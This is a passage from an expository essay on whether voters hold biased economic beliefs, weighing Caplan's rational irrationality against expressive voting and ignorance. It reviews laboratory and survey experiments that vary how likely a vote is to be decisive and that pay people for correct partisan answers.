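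The example makes it hard to maintain that the odds never matter. But Paulson could still say the commitment is conditional. A bus passenger who thinks the driver should turn left is committed to turning left if given the wheel, however unlikely that is. Likewise, people who think the tariff is best imply that they would choose it if the decision were theirs. Caplan predicts that they wouldn't, because having the deciding vote would make them think harder. His voters are therefore wrong about themselves as well as about tariffs, but they aren't incoherent.

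Manor's other reason is that political beliefs form differently from beliefs about obvious dangers. Everyone knows that jumping out of a high window is dangerous. But protecting an industry seems an obvious way to save jobs, and it took Adam Smith and David Ricardo to show what was wrong with that idea, so a protectionist doesn't have to deny anything he knows. Manor relies here on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which judges people by how well they use limited time and mental capacity instead of comparing them with a reasoner who has no limits. By this standard, it is rational for people to accept weaker evidence on questions where a mistake would do them little harm.

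This defence moves Caplan's theory closer to those of his critics. Caplan insists that the basic truths of economics are obvious to any adult of normal intelligence who calmly considers them, and he withdraws an earlier remark that they are "counterintuitive". Friedman does call them counterintuitive, and he argues from this that voters are merely ignorant. If trade policy is as hard to understand as Manor claims, people can get it wrong because they have better uses for their time, even if they don't enjoy protectionism, which is close to Lomasky's view.

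Manor also cites Murphy's later suggestion that these biases began as mental shortcuts that suited small groups of hunter-gatherers. Friedman had also recommended evolutionary psychology for understanding economic errors, but as part of his argument that ignorance explains them. Manor's voters differ from merely ignorant ones because, he claims, people can't enjoy the social and expressive rewards of a political opinion without strong conviction. This would explain why they are so sure of themselves, which the difficulty of economics cannot explain, since people who find a subject hard could remain undecided.

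### Do voters know that one vote hardly counts?

Caplan writes that much of his argument depends on people realising that they are very unlikely to influence an election. Donald Wittman, whom he quotes, thinks voters behave as if they believed the opposite. They bother to vote, and they seldom choose minor parties or write in a name, which they might do if they thought their votes could make no difference.

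Caplan replies that voting in presidential elections takes about an hour every four years, and that people may do it for entertainment, out of duty or to avoid criticism from friends. He thinks they avoid minor parties because they like to fit in, and because the media give them plenty of free information about the leading candidates. His answer about turnout is better than his answer about minor parties, since a secret ballot lets people vote for a minor party without anyone else knowing.

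People who avoid "wasting" a vote on a minor party may only be comparing the odds that their vote will be decisive. They can prefer one chance in ten million to one in a trillion without thinking that one in ten million is good. But a selfish voter with a hundredth of a cent at stake would have little reason to care about the difference. Avoiding minor parties is therefore some evidence that voters either care about other people or overestimate their chance of being decisive.

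In *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Friedman argues that the way people vote refutes rational ignorance, because they don't vote at random and so must think they know enough to choose. Somin replies, also in Cato Unbound, that this argument would be sound only if a vote had no chance of affecting the result. Somin's argument is stronger because, as he also says of altruists, a small chance of making a difference can justify voting without justifying much study.

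Gibbons reports another of Friedman's arguments in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*. Most people who decline to register to vote don't say it's because their vote would make no difference. If they have never considered the odds, the odds can't be why they decided not to study politics. Gibbons answers that people can respond to incentives unconsciously, and assumes that this applies to rational irrationality as well as to ignorance. A shopper who keeps overpaying will probably notice eventually, but whatever happens to a voter who is wrong about tariffs would have happened anyway. People could therefore learn to take more care over shopping than over voting without ever estimating the odds that their vote will matter.

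If voters do weigh their odds of deciding the referendum, they can misjudge those odds badly without affecting either model, as long as they are selfish. Let q be the chance a voter thinks they have of deciding the referendum, and replace p with q in the earlier examples. A selfish voter's perceived cost is q times $1,000. The mild altruist, who values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of their own, treats the country's $10 billion loss as a personal loss of $10 million, so their perceived cost is q times $10 million.

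| Chance the voter thinks they have (q) | Selfish voter: vote if voting yes is worth $2 | Selfish voter: bias if full bias is worth $5 | Mild altruist: vote if voting yes is worth $2 | Mild altruist: bias if full bias is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Yes | 0.99999 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | Yes | 0.9999 | No | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | No | 0 | No | 0 |

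If the true chance (p) that one vote decides the election is one in ten million, a selfish voter can overestimate it by a factor of ten thousand and still keep most of the bias. For the mild altruist, overestimating it by a factor of ten is enough to remove the bias. This is awkward for Caplan, who holds that most voters are unselfish. Friedman cited a poll in Cato Unbound in which voters said that their vote "really matters", and some of them may well overestimate p by more than a factor of ten.

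Bennett and Friedman accuse Caplan of treating voters as unselfish in one place and selfish in another. Caplan answers that voters don't try to maximise their own wealth, but do choose their political beliefs for their own psychological benefit and ignore the harm to society. This solves the problem of the mild altruist, whose bias would then depend only on how much his errors harm him personally. But it means that the same person wants to help the country's workers and makes no effort to check whether the tariff helps them. Many people may be like that, though this is a further assumption about voters and doesn't follow from the fact that single votes rarely decide elections.

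Expressive voters need some idea of p, the probability that their vote is decisive, only if they know that the tariff is harmful. Someone who knows this and votes for it anyway must think that the vote is unlikely to matter, or must enjoy the gesture enough to accept the risk. Someone who has never asked what the tariff will do isn't weighing any harm, so they don't need an opinion about p.

Voters who have no idea how likely their vote is to decide the outcome won't react when that probability falls from one in a million to one in ten million. They would still notice the much higher probability if they had to decide alone or on a committee of three.

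## Votes when the chance of deciding the outcome changes

Laboratory experimenters can set p, the probability that one person's choice decides the outcome, anywhere from zero to one. The low-cost theory of expressive voting predicts that some people who refuse to pay for a good cause when they decide alone will support it when they vote in a large group. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, reviewed nine experiments on this prediction. They judged that two clearly support it, three weakly support it and four don't support it, so they called the evidence mixed. Jean-Robert Tyran wrote or co-wrote three of the nine, and none of those three clearly supported the theory.

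### Keeping money or giving it to charity

The simplest experiment would ask people to decide alone whether to make Tullock's $100 gift and then to vote on the $100 tax. John Carter and Stephen Guerrette, who ran the first laboratory test in 1992, objected that a vote changes more than p, because the winning side also spends the losers' money and the charity receives far more than one person's gift. They therefore left voting out and gave each participant $2. Participants chose whether to donate part of it, knowing that their choice would take effect with either a high or a low probability. Tyran and Wagner judge the results inconclusive. Since nobody could lose more than $2, a lower probability could not reduce the expected cost of donating by much, and the experiment would probably have detected only a strong effect.

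Alastair Fischer (1996) put more money at stake in a class of 82 students. He drew one student at random, and 200 Australian dollars went either to that student or to a charity. The students made their choices before the draw, under eight rules. Under one rule, the drawn student's choice decided who got the money, so each student had a 1.2% chance of deciding. Under another, the whole class decided by majority, and Fischer estimated that a single vote had about a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. Under a third, only the other students' votes counted, so p was zero and voting for the charity cost a student nothing.

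Making generosity free had no significant effect across the whole class, but it did among the 20 students who changed their choice at least once. Looking only at them is reasonable, because someone who always makes the same choice can't reveal how the price affects them, but 20 students is a small sample. The other 62 chose the same thing whether or not it could cost them money. Their pleasure from supporting the charity must have been either negligible or worth more than the expected cost, which never exceeded about $2.40.

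Tyran (2004), in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, let 220 students vote in groups of 10 or 30. Each student had about $10, and if enough members voted yes, everyone's money went to charity, including that of students who had voted no. Tyran also asked the students how many others they expected to vote yes. In a group of 30 deciding by simple majority, voting yes has almost no expected cost for a student who expects 5 or 25 others to do so, but may well mean giving away $10 for one who expects about 15. The low-cost theory therefore predicts many yes votes from students who expect a lopsided result and fewer from those who expect a close one.

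Approval instead tended to rise with the number of other yes votes a student expected. Tyran concluded that expressive voting was common but that expectations changed how much people enjoyed it rather than what it cost them. Schuessler's theory allows for this kind of bandwagon, in which a vote is worth more if others cast it too. But people often assume that others think as they do, so a student who already wanted to donate may have expected more yes votes. In that case, the expectation would not have caused the vote.

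Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert (2013) reduced this problem by giving voters different information about how earlier groups had voted. In eight referendums with 418 participants, people voted for a donation more often if the charity was popular with others and if they considered it important. They were also more generous when they thought their own vote was unlikely to decide the result. This is one of the two experiments that Tyran and Wagner count as clear support, although Bischoff and Egbert did not determine how strong each motive was.

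Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, in *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*, found similar behaviour in committees. Members voted on a proposal, framed as a charitable donation, that would cost all of them money if it passed. Enlarging the committee or requiring more yes votes makes one member's vote less likely to be decisive, and each change raised the share of members who voted yes. The stricter rule is useful in experiments because it lowers p without changing the number of people.

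### Sharing money within a group

Other experimenters replaced the charity with a choice about how a group should divide its own money. Several of them controlled p exactly by using a random dictator. Everybody chooses, and a computer then picks one person, whose choice applies to the whole group. With ten possible dictators, each has a 10% chance of deciding.

Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) used this method with 104 participants, in groups of 4 to 24. Some members of each group could not vote, and the rest could vote for a fair option, which gave the group more money in total, or a selfish one, which gave more to those allowed to vote. They paid a small fee to vote but could abstain for free. The chance that a vote would decide the outcome ranged from 9% to 100%, and as it fell, the fair option's share of the votes rose. Tyran and Wagner count this as the other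 clear success.

The fee makes this result harder to interpret. If voting costs 10 cents and the selfish option is worth an extra dollar, a selfish participant should pay to vote only when p is above 10%. When selfish participants stay out, the remaining voters are fairer on average, even if nobody has become fairer. Something like this happened in the experiment, because selfish votes fell faster than fair votes rose. Even so, fewer than half of those who voted chose the fair option.

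Moses Shayo and Alon Harel (2012) tested much smaller probabilities. Their 360 participants voted in groups of six on how to divide $50 among four members. The other two were observers, who had a vote but no money at stake. Among the members with money at stake, 29% voted for equal shares when they had a 24% chance of deciding the outcome, and 40% did when the chance was 0.01%. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a gap this large would turn up by luck in up to one in ten such experiments if the chance of deciding made no difference.

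In all experiments of this kind, a purely selfish person has little reason to pay attention when a vote hardly matters, and may vote for the fair option by mistake. Shayo and Harel therefore added a third option that paid the decisive voter the same as another option but left the other three with less. Nobody has a good reason to choose it, so the votes for it give a rough idea of how many people are choosing carelessly.

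Their results pose another problem for the low-cost theory. When a vote had a 0.01% chance of deciding the outcome, supporting equal shares had an expected cost of less than half a cent, since even the full $50 would be worth only half a cent at those odds. Yet 60% of voters did not vote for equality. A dislike of equal shares is an unlikely explanation, since between 75% and 100% of the observers chose them. People who stood to gain seem to have voted in their own financial interest, even when it was worth less than half a cent. This is what Hanson and Cowen's objection predicts, because if the pleasure of an expressive vote shrinks with the chance of deciding the outcome, a small expected cost can still outweigh it.

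Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) found that the chance of deciding the outcome had no significant effect on how people voted. They gave 459 participants $5, $10 or $15 each and put them in groups of nine, which chose between keeping the original amounts and sharing the money equally. Some groups decided by majority, while in others one randomly chosen member decided and the rest also made a choice, knowing that it could not count. About 49% of all choices were for equal shares. Participants' political ideology had some influence on their votes, but no more when their chance of deciding was low. If ideology were mainly something people like to express, it should have mattered more when a vote was less likely to affect their earnings.

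Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber got a similar result from groups of five that voted on whether to move money from two rich members to one poor member. Rich members who thought their vote would decide the outcome were no less willing to give up the money than those who thought it wouldn't. In a related experiment by Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2012), those who expected to be decisive were somewhat less generous, but the difference was not statistically significant.

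All of these experimenters treated fairness or charity as the thing people want to express. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, object that a right-wing voter may take more pride in supporting efficiency. Their participants voted by majority, in electorates of different sizes, between equal incomes and unequal incomes with a higher total. Take a left-wing participant who would earn D dollars more under the unequal option, gets E dollars' worth of pleasure from voting for equality, and values equality actually winning at V dollars. She votes for equality if

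E > p(D − V).

If V is greater than D, she would choose equality even if her vote decided the outcome, so her support for it need not be expressive. If D is greater, she switches to equality once p is small enough.

Left-wing participants who voted were no less likely to vote in line with their ideology in larger electorates, which Wiese and Jong-A-Pin count as expressive voting. Right-wing participants showed no such pattern. The left-wing result is weak evidence of expressive voting, because people whose V is greater than D would also vote for equality in an electorate of any size. The finding on turnout is more informative. Voting cost money, and participants without a clear ideology were more likely to abstain, especially in large electorates. This is what we would expect if ideological people enjoy voting enough to keep doing it after their material reason to vote has gone.

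### Why the experiments disagree

Enlarging the group to lower p also changes what a deciding vote would do. In Tyran's groups of 30, the deciding vote sent about $300 to charity, compared with about $100 in a group of 10. A participant who cares about the charity can therefore do more good with a deciding vote in the larger group, for the same $10 of their own money. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan make this argument about real elections. If more people vote yes in a larger group, they may be voting expressively, or they may be altruists who want the donation to go through.

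The random-dictator method avoids some of these problems but creates others. Tyran and Wagner point out that a dictator is fully responsible for the outcome, whereas voters can tell themselves that everyone shares the blame. This could make people fairer as dictators than as voters. The method also makes p unusually noticeable, because participants see a number that real voters never see. Many people also find probabilities hard to think about.

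Participants may also misjudge the odds even when they try to estimate them. Ingolf Dittmann and colleagues (2014) studied how much people would pay for the right to vote. The amounts were consistent with people voting to influence the result and overestimating their chance of doing so, but not with purely instrumental or purely expressive motives. If participants in the other experiments made the same mistake, they would have overestimated the expected cost of an expressive vote when p was low.

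Averages can also hide opposite responses. In Swedish surveys by Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman, most people seemed to have more than one motive for voting, including self-interest, social norms and the wish to express an opinion. An experiment that finds no average effect may include some people who become more generous when their own vote hardly matters and others who then care less about the charity. Still, if the effect were as strong as Brennan and Lomasky's examples require, it should have been easy to find. Their patriots switch from peace to war because voting cuts the expected loss from expressing patriotism by a factor of a thousand or more. Shayo and Harel cut the expected cost of choosing equality by a factor of 2,400, and 11 more voters in every hundred chose it.

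### Voters who can avoid the facts

In these experiments, the participants know what each option will do, so false beliefs about the policy can have almost no effect on their votes. A student who gives away $10 knows that she will no longer have it, whereas a voter who supports a tariff may think that it will make him richer. The experiments test whether people support a good cause more readily when doing so is cheaper. Even a perfect result would not show whether real protectionists know what tariffs do.

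In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, Momsen and Ohndorf (2022) came closer to that question by letting some voters stay ignorant. They ran their experiment in Innsbruck in 2019 with 376 participants, mostly students. Each participant made 24 choices between two options that differed in how much they paid and how much they contributed to carbon offsets. Option A always contributed €1.50 per person, and option B contributed either €3 or nothing, with equal probability. In half the situations, the greener option paid between 50 cents and €2 less. Two of the choices counted for payment.

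Some participants chose alone, as consumers buying a product. Others voted by majority in groups of 3 or 11, and the rest were in groups of 3 where one randomly selected member's choice decided the outcome. When everybody could see the contributions, voters in groups of 11 chose selfishly less often than voters in groups of 3, as the low-cost theory predicts. But the consumers, who were certain to get what they chose, were the least selfish. This is the opposite of Brennan and Lomasky's contrast between voting and shopping. Momsen and Ohndorf suggest that voters may have hesitated to reduce the earnings of others in their group, which consumers did not have to consider.

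Altruism could also explain the difference between the two group sizes. If each of the other voters is equally likely to choose either option, a single vote has a 50% chance of deciding the outcome in a group of 3 and about a 25% chance in a group of 11. A deciding vote for the greener option adds €4.50 to the offsets in the small group and €16.50 in the large one, so a green vote adds an average of about €2.25 in the small group and €4 in the large one. Someone who wants to protect the climate therefore has a stronger reason to vote green in the larger group, even if they get no pleasure from the gesture, unless they worry more about the cost to the other members.

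In the other half of the experiment, Momsen and Ohndorf hid option B's contribution behind a button. Clicking it nominally cost one cent, but the experimenters rounded earnings up to the next ten cents, so nobody lost money by clicking. The differences in selfishness disappeared. People avoided the information mainly in the groups of 11 and the individual purchases, the two settings where people with full information had made the most green choices. Momsen and Ohndorf conclude that avoiding information replaced expressive voting as a way of dealing with a bad conscience.

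This counts against the idea that people seek out cheap chances to feel virtuous. Voters in the groups of 11 could have clicked to find out which option was greener, then enjoyed voting for it at a low expected cost. Many instead chose the better-paid option without knowing whether it was worse for the climate.

Caplan's account also includes avoiding unpleasant facts, but these voters did not need a false belief. Someone who never clicked could still think, correctly, that option B had a 50% chance of contributing nothing. These voters resemble the one who turns down a free report on tariffs to protect her peace of mind, except that they were also protecting their earnings. The consumers avoided information too, even though their p was high. The fact they avoided was about the climate rather than their own pay, so in Caplan's terms their ignorance cost them nothing.

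### Partisans who answer alone or by vote

In *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, Robbett and Matthews (2018) varied the chance that a person's vote would decide the outcome. They asked Democrats and Republicans multiple-choice factual questions about climate change, immigration, police shootings and other political topics. For example, one question asked how much the average global temperature had changed.

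Malka and Adelman summarise the experiment's design and main numbers in *Expressive Survey Responding*. In June 2016, 627 partisans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks each answered six political questions from a pool of ten and one neutral question from a pool of three. Some answered alone and earned $1 for each correct answer. Others voted in groups of 5 or 25 and earned the dollar only if a majority of the group was correct. Within each group size, some participants had no help, some could look at information for free, and some could buy it for 50 cents a question.

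The partisan gap is the difference between the average answers of the two parties' supporters, as a share of the answer scale. The table gives results for participants who had no information. The figures for p assume that each other voter is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| How people answered | p | Expected value of a correct answer | Partisan gap | Correct answers that were unwelcome to one's own party |
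|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | $1 | About 5% | 32% |
| In a group of 5 | 0.38 | 38 cents | About 13% | About 22% |
| In a group of 25 | 0.16 | 16 cents | About 13% | About 18% |

People were much more partisan when they voted than when they answered alone, even though nobody else saw how they voted. The gap was about the same in both group sizes, although a correct answer was worth less than half as much in the larger group. People did give unwelcome correct answers slightly less often in the larger group. Perhaps most voters notice that the decision is no longer theirs alone but don't work out how likely their vote is to decide the outcome.

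Voters were also less likely than individuals to buy information, and Robbett and Matthews report that voters generally chose to stay uninformed when they had to pay. Rational ignorance predicts this. Suppose someone has a 32% chance of answering correctly without the information and would know the correct answer with it. The information is then worth 68 cents to them if they answer alone, but only about 26 cents in a group of 5 and 11 cents in a group of 25. At a price of 50 cents, only someone answering alone should buy it.

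Participants looked up information more often for neutral questions than for political ones whether or not they had to pay, so price cannot explain the difference. They may have wanted to avoid learning something unwelcome about their own side, as Caplan would expect. Or they may have thought they already knew the political answers, which would support Friedman's view that people find politics simple.

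### Did the voters know the right answers?

Robbett and Matthews think the voters were mostly using a vote that probably wouldn't matter to express support for their party. They argue that if the gap came from different beliefs, it should have been just as large among people who answered alone. On this reading, Democrats and Republicans broadly agree about the facts. Robbett and Matthews also found that Republicans were, on balance, more expressive than Democrats.

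Caplan can reject the assumption behind that argument, because in his theory beliefs themselves depend on p. On this view, people think harder and become less partisan when their own answer decides whether they get the dollar, but in a group of 25 they go along with whatever feels right and sincerely believe it. Each participant answered either alone or in a group, so nobody could observe what a voter would have said alone, or whether the same person's beliefs changed. Both theories predict the larger gap among voters.

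Other results limit how much either theory can explain. Even when people answered alone and a dollar depended on being right, they got 68% of the questions with unwelcome answers wrong, apparently because most of them did not know the answers. The error rate was 10 to 14 percentage points higher when people voted, and that increase is the most that can be attributed to people who knew the right answer but voted for the wrong one to cheer for their side. In this experiment, then, ignorance caused much more error than expressive voting or rational irrationality.

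Making information available cut the gap among voters by about half, but did not reduce it among people who answered alone. Voters who already knew the truth and ignored it to cheer for their party should not change their answers after reading it again, so cheering cannot easily explain the half that disappeared. Stubborn belief cannot easily explain it either, since Caplan expects people to resist unwelcome evidence. Many voters may have guessed in their party's favour without thinking very hard, so that a figure on the screen was enough to correct them. But cheering could still explain part of the change if people find it harder to cheer for an answer they have just seen to be false.

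Of these designs, this experiment comes closest to testing the two theories, but a question about last year's temperature is easier to settle than one about tariffs. A participant can accept an official temperature figure without giving up any larger belief. Someone who has read that a tariff raised prices can still think it saved jobs.

### The same experiment with COVID-19 questions

In spring 2020, Robbett and Matthews repeated the experiment with more than 600 Americans, using questions about the pandemic. They describe the results in Nieman Lab's *Democrats and Republicans disagree about Covid-19 facts* (2020). One question asked how many tests per million residents the United States had completed, when Italy had completed about 3,000. The correct option was between 100 and 2,000. Participants again answered either alone or as voters, in groups of nine that needed at least five correct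 votes.

| Share who answered that the US had tested as much as Italy or more | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a group | 34.2% | 14.2% | 20.0 points |
| Answering alone | 33.7% | 12.6% | 21.1 points |

The party difference was no smaller among people who answered alone. Robbett and Matthews found a similar pattern on a question about the death rate. They had expected Americans to agree on such facts despite the heated political debate, but concluded that these partisans sincerely believed different things.

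If they are right, Caplan's claim that people sincerely hold false political beliefs has some support, although most Republicans did not choose the flattering answers. His theory also predicts that people will be more accurate when they lose more by being wrong, and there was hardly any sign of that. He could reply that the reward was too small or that people had too little time to reconsider. That reply would make the larger gap among voters in 2016 harder to explain, because people who answered alone in that experiment became less partisan without being given days to think.

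A simpler explanation is that Republicans and Democrats had heard different things. Robbett and Matthews suggest that conflicting information early in the pandemic may have led people in each party to believe different accounts. Testing numbers were also new and changing quickly, and people who have never seen the right figure cannot give it, even for a reward. The answers would then fit Friedman's view that voters make honest mistakes as well as they fit Caplan's view that voters hold beliefs they find pleasant. However, Robbett and Matthews point out that the 2016 questions were just as politically charged, so partisan media alone cannot explain why the two experiments differ.

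The two results show why it is risky to infer what voters believe from one set of questions. In 2016, people often gave partisan answers in a group that they would not give when a dollar depended on them, whereas in 2020 they would usually give the same answers with the dollar at stake. Protectionists' answers about tariffs could follow either pattern.

### Voting on the rules of a market

A better experiment would let people vote on an economic policy that would then apply to them. In 2011, Eric Crampton proposed one based on a double auction, a laboratory market in which buyers and sellers announce prices and trade when their prices match. Participants would trade labour as workers and employers. After a few rounds, they would vote on a change to the rules, such as a minimum wage, and then trade under the winning rules. Later votes would offer other changes, some making the market more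 efficient and others less, described in more or less emotional language. The experimenter would vary the chance that any one person's vote decided the rules.

Suppose ten workers and ten employers gain $100 in total from trading freely, and a minimum wage reduces this to $70 because some workers no longer find jobs, an average loss of $1.50 per person. By voting for the minimum wage, a person who is certain to decide the outcome would lose $1.50 on average, and a person with a 1 in 100 chance of deciding it would lose 1.5 cents. If people vote for it only when their chance of deciding the outcome is low, either they enjoy supporting it or they have let themselves believe that it works.

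The experimenter would have to make sure that the policy harms the people who vote for it. Workers who keep their jobs may earn more under a minimum wage, so a worker who expects to keep their job could support it out of self-interest. Assigning everyone a new role at random after the vote would solve this, because voters wouldn't know whether they would be workers or employers.

To separate the two theories, the experimenter would also need to ask people before each vote how they expected the minimum wage to affect average earnings. Expressive voters who had learned from the early rounds would predict a loss and vote for the minimum wage anyway. Rationally irrational voters would predict a gain when p was low and a loss when p was high.

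Crampton said in 2011 that he had not seen anyone run such an experiment. Robbett and Matthews later varied the chance that a vote would decide the outcome, using questions on which partisans could deceive themselves, but their participants did not have to live under the winning answer. In the experiments on sharing money, people lived with the result, but the experimenters told them beforehand what each option would do. Crampton's traders would have to learn from experience how a policy works, as voters do, and they could misread that experience in whatever way they found pleasant.

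### Close and lopsided elections

Both theories predict that selfish voters will take almost no more care in close elections than in lopsided ones, even though p is higher in close ones. In a national referendum, supporting the tariff costs them a hundredth of a cent in an even race and, by Ord's lower bound, a fiftieth of that if one side has only a 1% chance of winning. A voter who gets $2 worth of pleasure from supporting it would do so in either race, and one who enjoys believing in it would be hardly any less biased in the closer race.

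The closeness of a race could change how people who care about others vote. The mild altruist has about $1 at stake in the even race and 2 cents in the lopsided one. If the gesture of supporting the tariff is worth 50 cents to them, they should oppose it when the race is close and support it when it isn't. But close races also bring more campaigning and news, so voters may choose differently because they know more, not because their vote is more likely to decide the outcome. Since the ballot is secret, researchers also usually cannot check how a particular person voted.

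Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) studied French overseas territories that used to vote in presidential elections after exit polls from the mainland had become public. According to Tyran and Wagner, this information reduced turnout by about 11%, but many people still voted although their votes could no longer affect the result. Some people therefore seem to vote only when they think it might matter, while many others have a different reason, such as duty, habit or the wish to support a candidate. However, the study is about whether people vote, so it doesn't show how someone who votes out of duty chooses a candidate.

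Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union is closer to the tariff example. Many observers had expected Leave to lose. Afterwards, some people who had voted Leave out of patriotism or in protest said they would have voted Remain if they had known Leave could win. In Nieman Lab, Robbett and Matthews cite polls in which the number of Leave voters with regrets was similar to the margin of victory, and suggest that a less expressive electorate might have chosen differently.

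A voter who says "I never thought we would win" sounds expressive, because the regret is about the odds of winning rather than the effects of leaving. But a poll that only counts regrets also includes people who believed leaving would make Britain richer and changed their minds when the pound fell or the result began to look risky. To tell the two groups apart, a pollster would have had to ask the same people before the referendum what they expected to happen if Leave won.

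## Whether payment changes what people say is true

When pollsters ask voters what a policy will do, voters may say what they believe, or only what makes their own side look good. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, the last full year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, note that political scientists usually took such answers as evidence that the two parties' supporters see different facts.

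Researchers can test whether people believe their survey answers by offering money for correct ones. Suppose a survey asks about unemployment and pays a randomly chosen half of its participants a dollar for each correct answer. If the gap between the answers of different parties' supporters is smaller in the paid half, part of the gap in the unpaid half must have come from how people answered, because the money contains no information about unemployment.

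Payment may change answers because some people were misreporting, also called cheerleading. A Democrat knows that unemployment fell but says it rose, because she dislikes praising Reagan. If offered a dollar for the right answer, she gives it, because she values the dollar more than the gesture. Another possible reason is congenial inference. The Democrat doesn't know the figure, but she thinks Reagan is a bad president, so she infers that unemployment probably rose. With a dollar at stake, she thinks harder and remembers that her sister easily found work after losing a job.

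Misreporting resembles expressive voting by someone who knows the truth, and congenial inference resembles rational irrationality. The second resemblance is looser, because Caplan's tariff voter enjoys his belief all year and gets angry when someone challenges it, whereas the Democrat in the survey may have formed her opinion about unemployment only a few seconds before she gave it.

### What a dollar does to the partisan gap

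Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments with questions about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They started from a model of cheerleading, which Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) set out in the working-paper version. Take a question with two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Let s be the probability that the respondent gives to the flattering answer, c the pleasure of cheering, h the value of being right for its own sake, and m the payment for a correct answer. The respondent gives the flattering answer if

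c > (h + m)(1 − 2s).

Suppose a Democrat values cheering for her party at 20 cents and being right at 10 cents. If she is 90% sure that inflation fell under Reagan, saying so instead of saying that it rose raises her chance of being right by 80 percentage points. Without payment, that gain is worth 8 cents to her, less than cheering, so she says that inflation rose. If a correct answer also pays a dollar, the gain is worth 88 cents, and she says that it fell. But if she is only 55% sure that it fell, the gain is worth 11 cents even with the dollar, and she keeps cheering. Payment for correct answers therefore does little to stop people from cheering when they are unsure of the facts.

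Bullock and colleagues therefore also paid some participants for answering "don't know", though less than for a correct answer. If a question has five possible answers, our Democrat's blind guess is worth 22 cents on average, or 42 cents if we include the pleasure she gets from cheering. She would rather answer "don't know" and receive 50 cents.

In the first experiment, participants earned a lottery entry for each correct answer, worth about 17 cents on average. The partisan gap fell from 12% of the answer scale to 5%. In the second, participants earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and the gap fell from 15% to 6%. When Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know", the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

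The "don't know" result doesn't easily fit either of the voters Caplan describes. Someone who admits ignorance for less than a dollar is neither a confident believer nor a cheerleader who knows the truth. When participants could say "don't know" but earned nothing for it, they did so for only 15% of answers. Many people seem to give partisan answers to questions they know they can't answer. They are more like the expressive voter who has never asked what the tariff does.

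Prior and colleagues found similar effects in nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president. They asked about unemployment, the federal debt, health insurance and other economic facts, with a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers. They counted how often people made errors that favored their own party and subtracted how often they made errors that favored the other. Across both surveys, paying people $1 or $2 per correct answer cut this difference from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. In 2008, a third group received no payment but read an appeal, partly in red type, saying it was "really important" to answer accurately.

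| Answers in 2008 | No payment or appeal | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that flattered one's own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors that flattered the other party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |

The appeal removed about as much bias as the payment did, but hardly anyone became more accurate. People made fewer errors in their own party's favour and more in the other party's. If they had been hiding right answers they already knew, the appeal should have led them to give those answers. The pattern looks more like people guessing with less bias towards their own party, or favouring the other party to compensate. The evidence on payment is less clear, since a $1 payment in 2004 raised the share of correct answers from 31.5% to 37.2%.

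Payment and appeals made no difference to people who knew little about politics, and had the largest effect on those who knew a lot. Without payment or appeals, the best-informed people were also the most biased. Prior and colleagues had predicted this, because only someone who has the facts can choose to withhold them. But well-informed people can also recall more when they try harder, so the result fits congenial inference too.

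### Caplan's reply

Bullock and colleagues thought their results should ease worries about whether voters can hold politicians to account, and Prior and colleagues called theirs "good news for democracy". In a post on Econlib (2013), Caplan welcomed the size of the effects but objected to the interpretation and the optimism. He accepts that payment would shrink the partisan gap if partisans had been insincere, but argues that it would also do so if they sincerely believed their answers and applied more "intellectual self-discipline" once errors cost them money. He finds it hard to believe that seemingly self-righteous partisans are lying, and much easier to believe that they are intellectually lazy.

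Caplan also objects that nobody pays voters to be right. Elections are therefore more like the unpaid half of the experiment than the paid half, and partisan bias should affect real votes whether it comes from insincerity or irrationality. This is surely correct for a selfish voter, since the smallest payment that Bullock and colleagues offered, 10 cents, was a thousand times the expected cost to her of a wrong vote on the tariff. But a mild altruist has about $1 at stake in a national referendum, so she resembles someone in the best-paid group. For the objection to cover her, Caplan needs his further assumption that people who care about their country still don't check their beliefs for its sake.

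Experimenters who pay for accuracy also have to rule out other explanations for changes in people's answers. Participants might look up the answers, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. Bullock and Lenz (2019) consider both possibilities in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*. Time limits make it hard to look things up. If participants had been trying to please liberal academics, payment should have had the most effect on questions whose correct answers favour the Democrats, but in Bullock and colleagues' data it had more effect on those whose correct answers favour the Republicans.

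### A smaller effect than it first seemed

By 2019, Bullock and Lenz could cite nine experiments, six of which had cut the partisan gap by at least half. They suggested that misreporting and congenial inference together might account for at least half of the gap. A 2026 review by Matthew Graham lowered that estimate by reanalysing the original data from 44 American studies with about 71,000 participants. On average, the gap was 19% of the answer scale in ordinary survey conditions and 14% when researchers tried to get people to answer sincerely or carefully, a reduction of about a quarter. Paying for correct answers worked better than most other methods and cut the gap by about a third.

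Graham found strong evidence of the effect for questions about the economy, guns and immigration, but little for COVID-19, which matches the difference between Robbett and Matthews's experiments of 2016 and 2020. He also found that Democrats and Republicans agreed more than talk of separate realities suggests. Across 242 questions, most of which researchers had chosen because they expected partisan answers, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers correlated at 0.81 even without payment.

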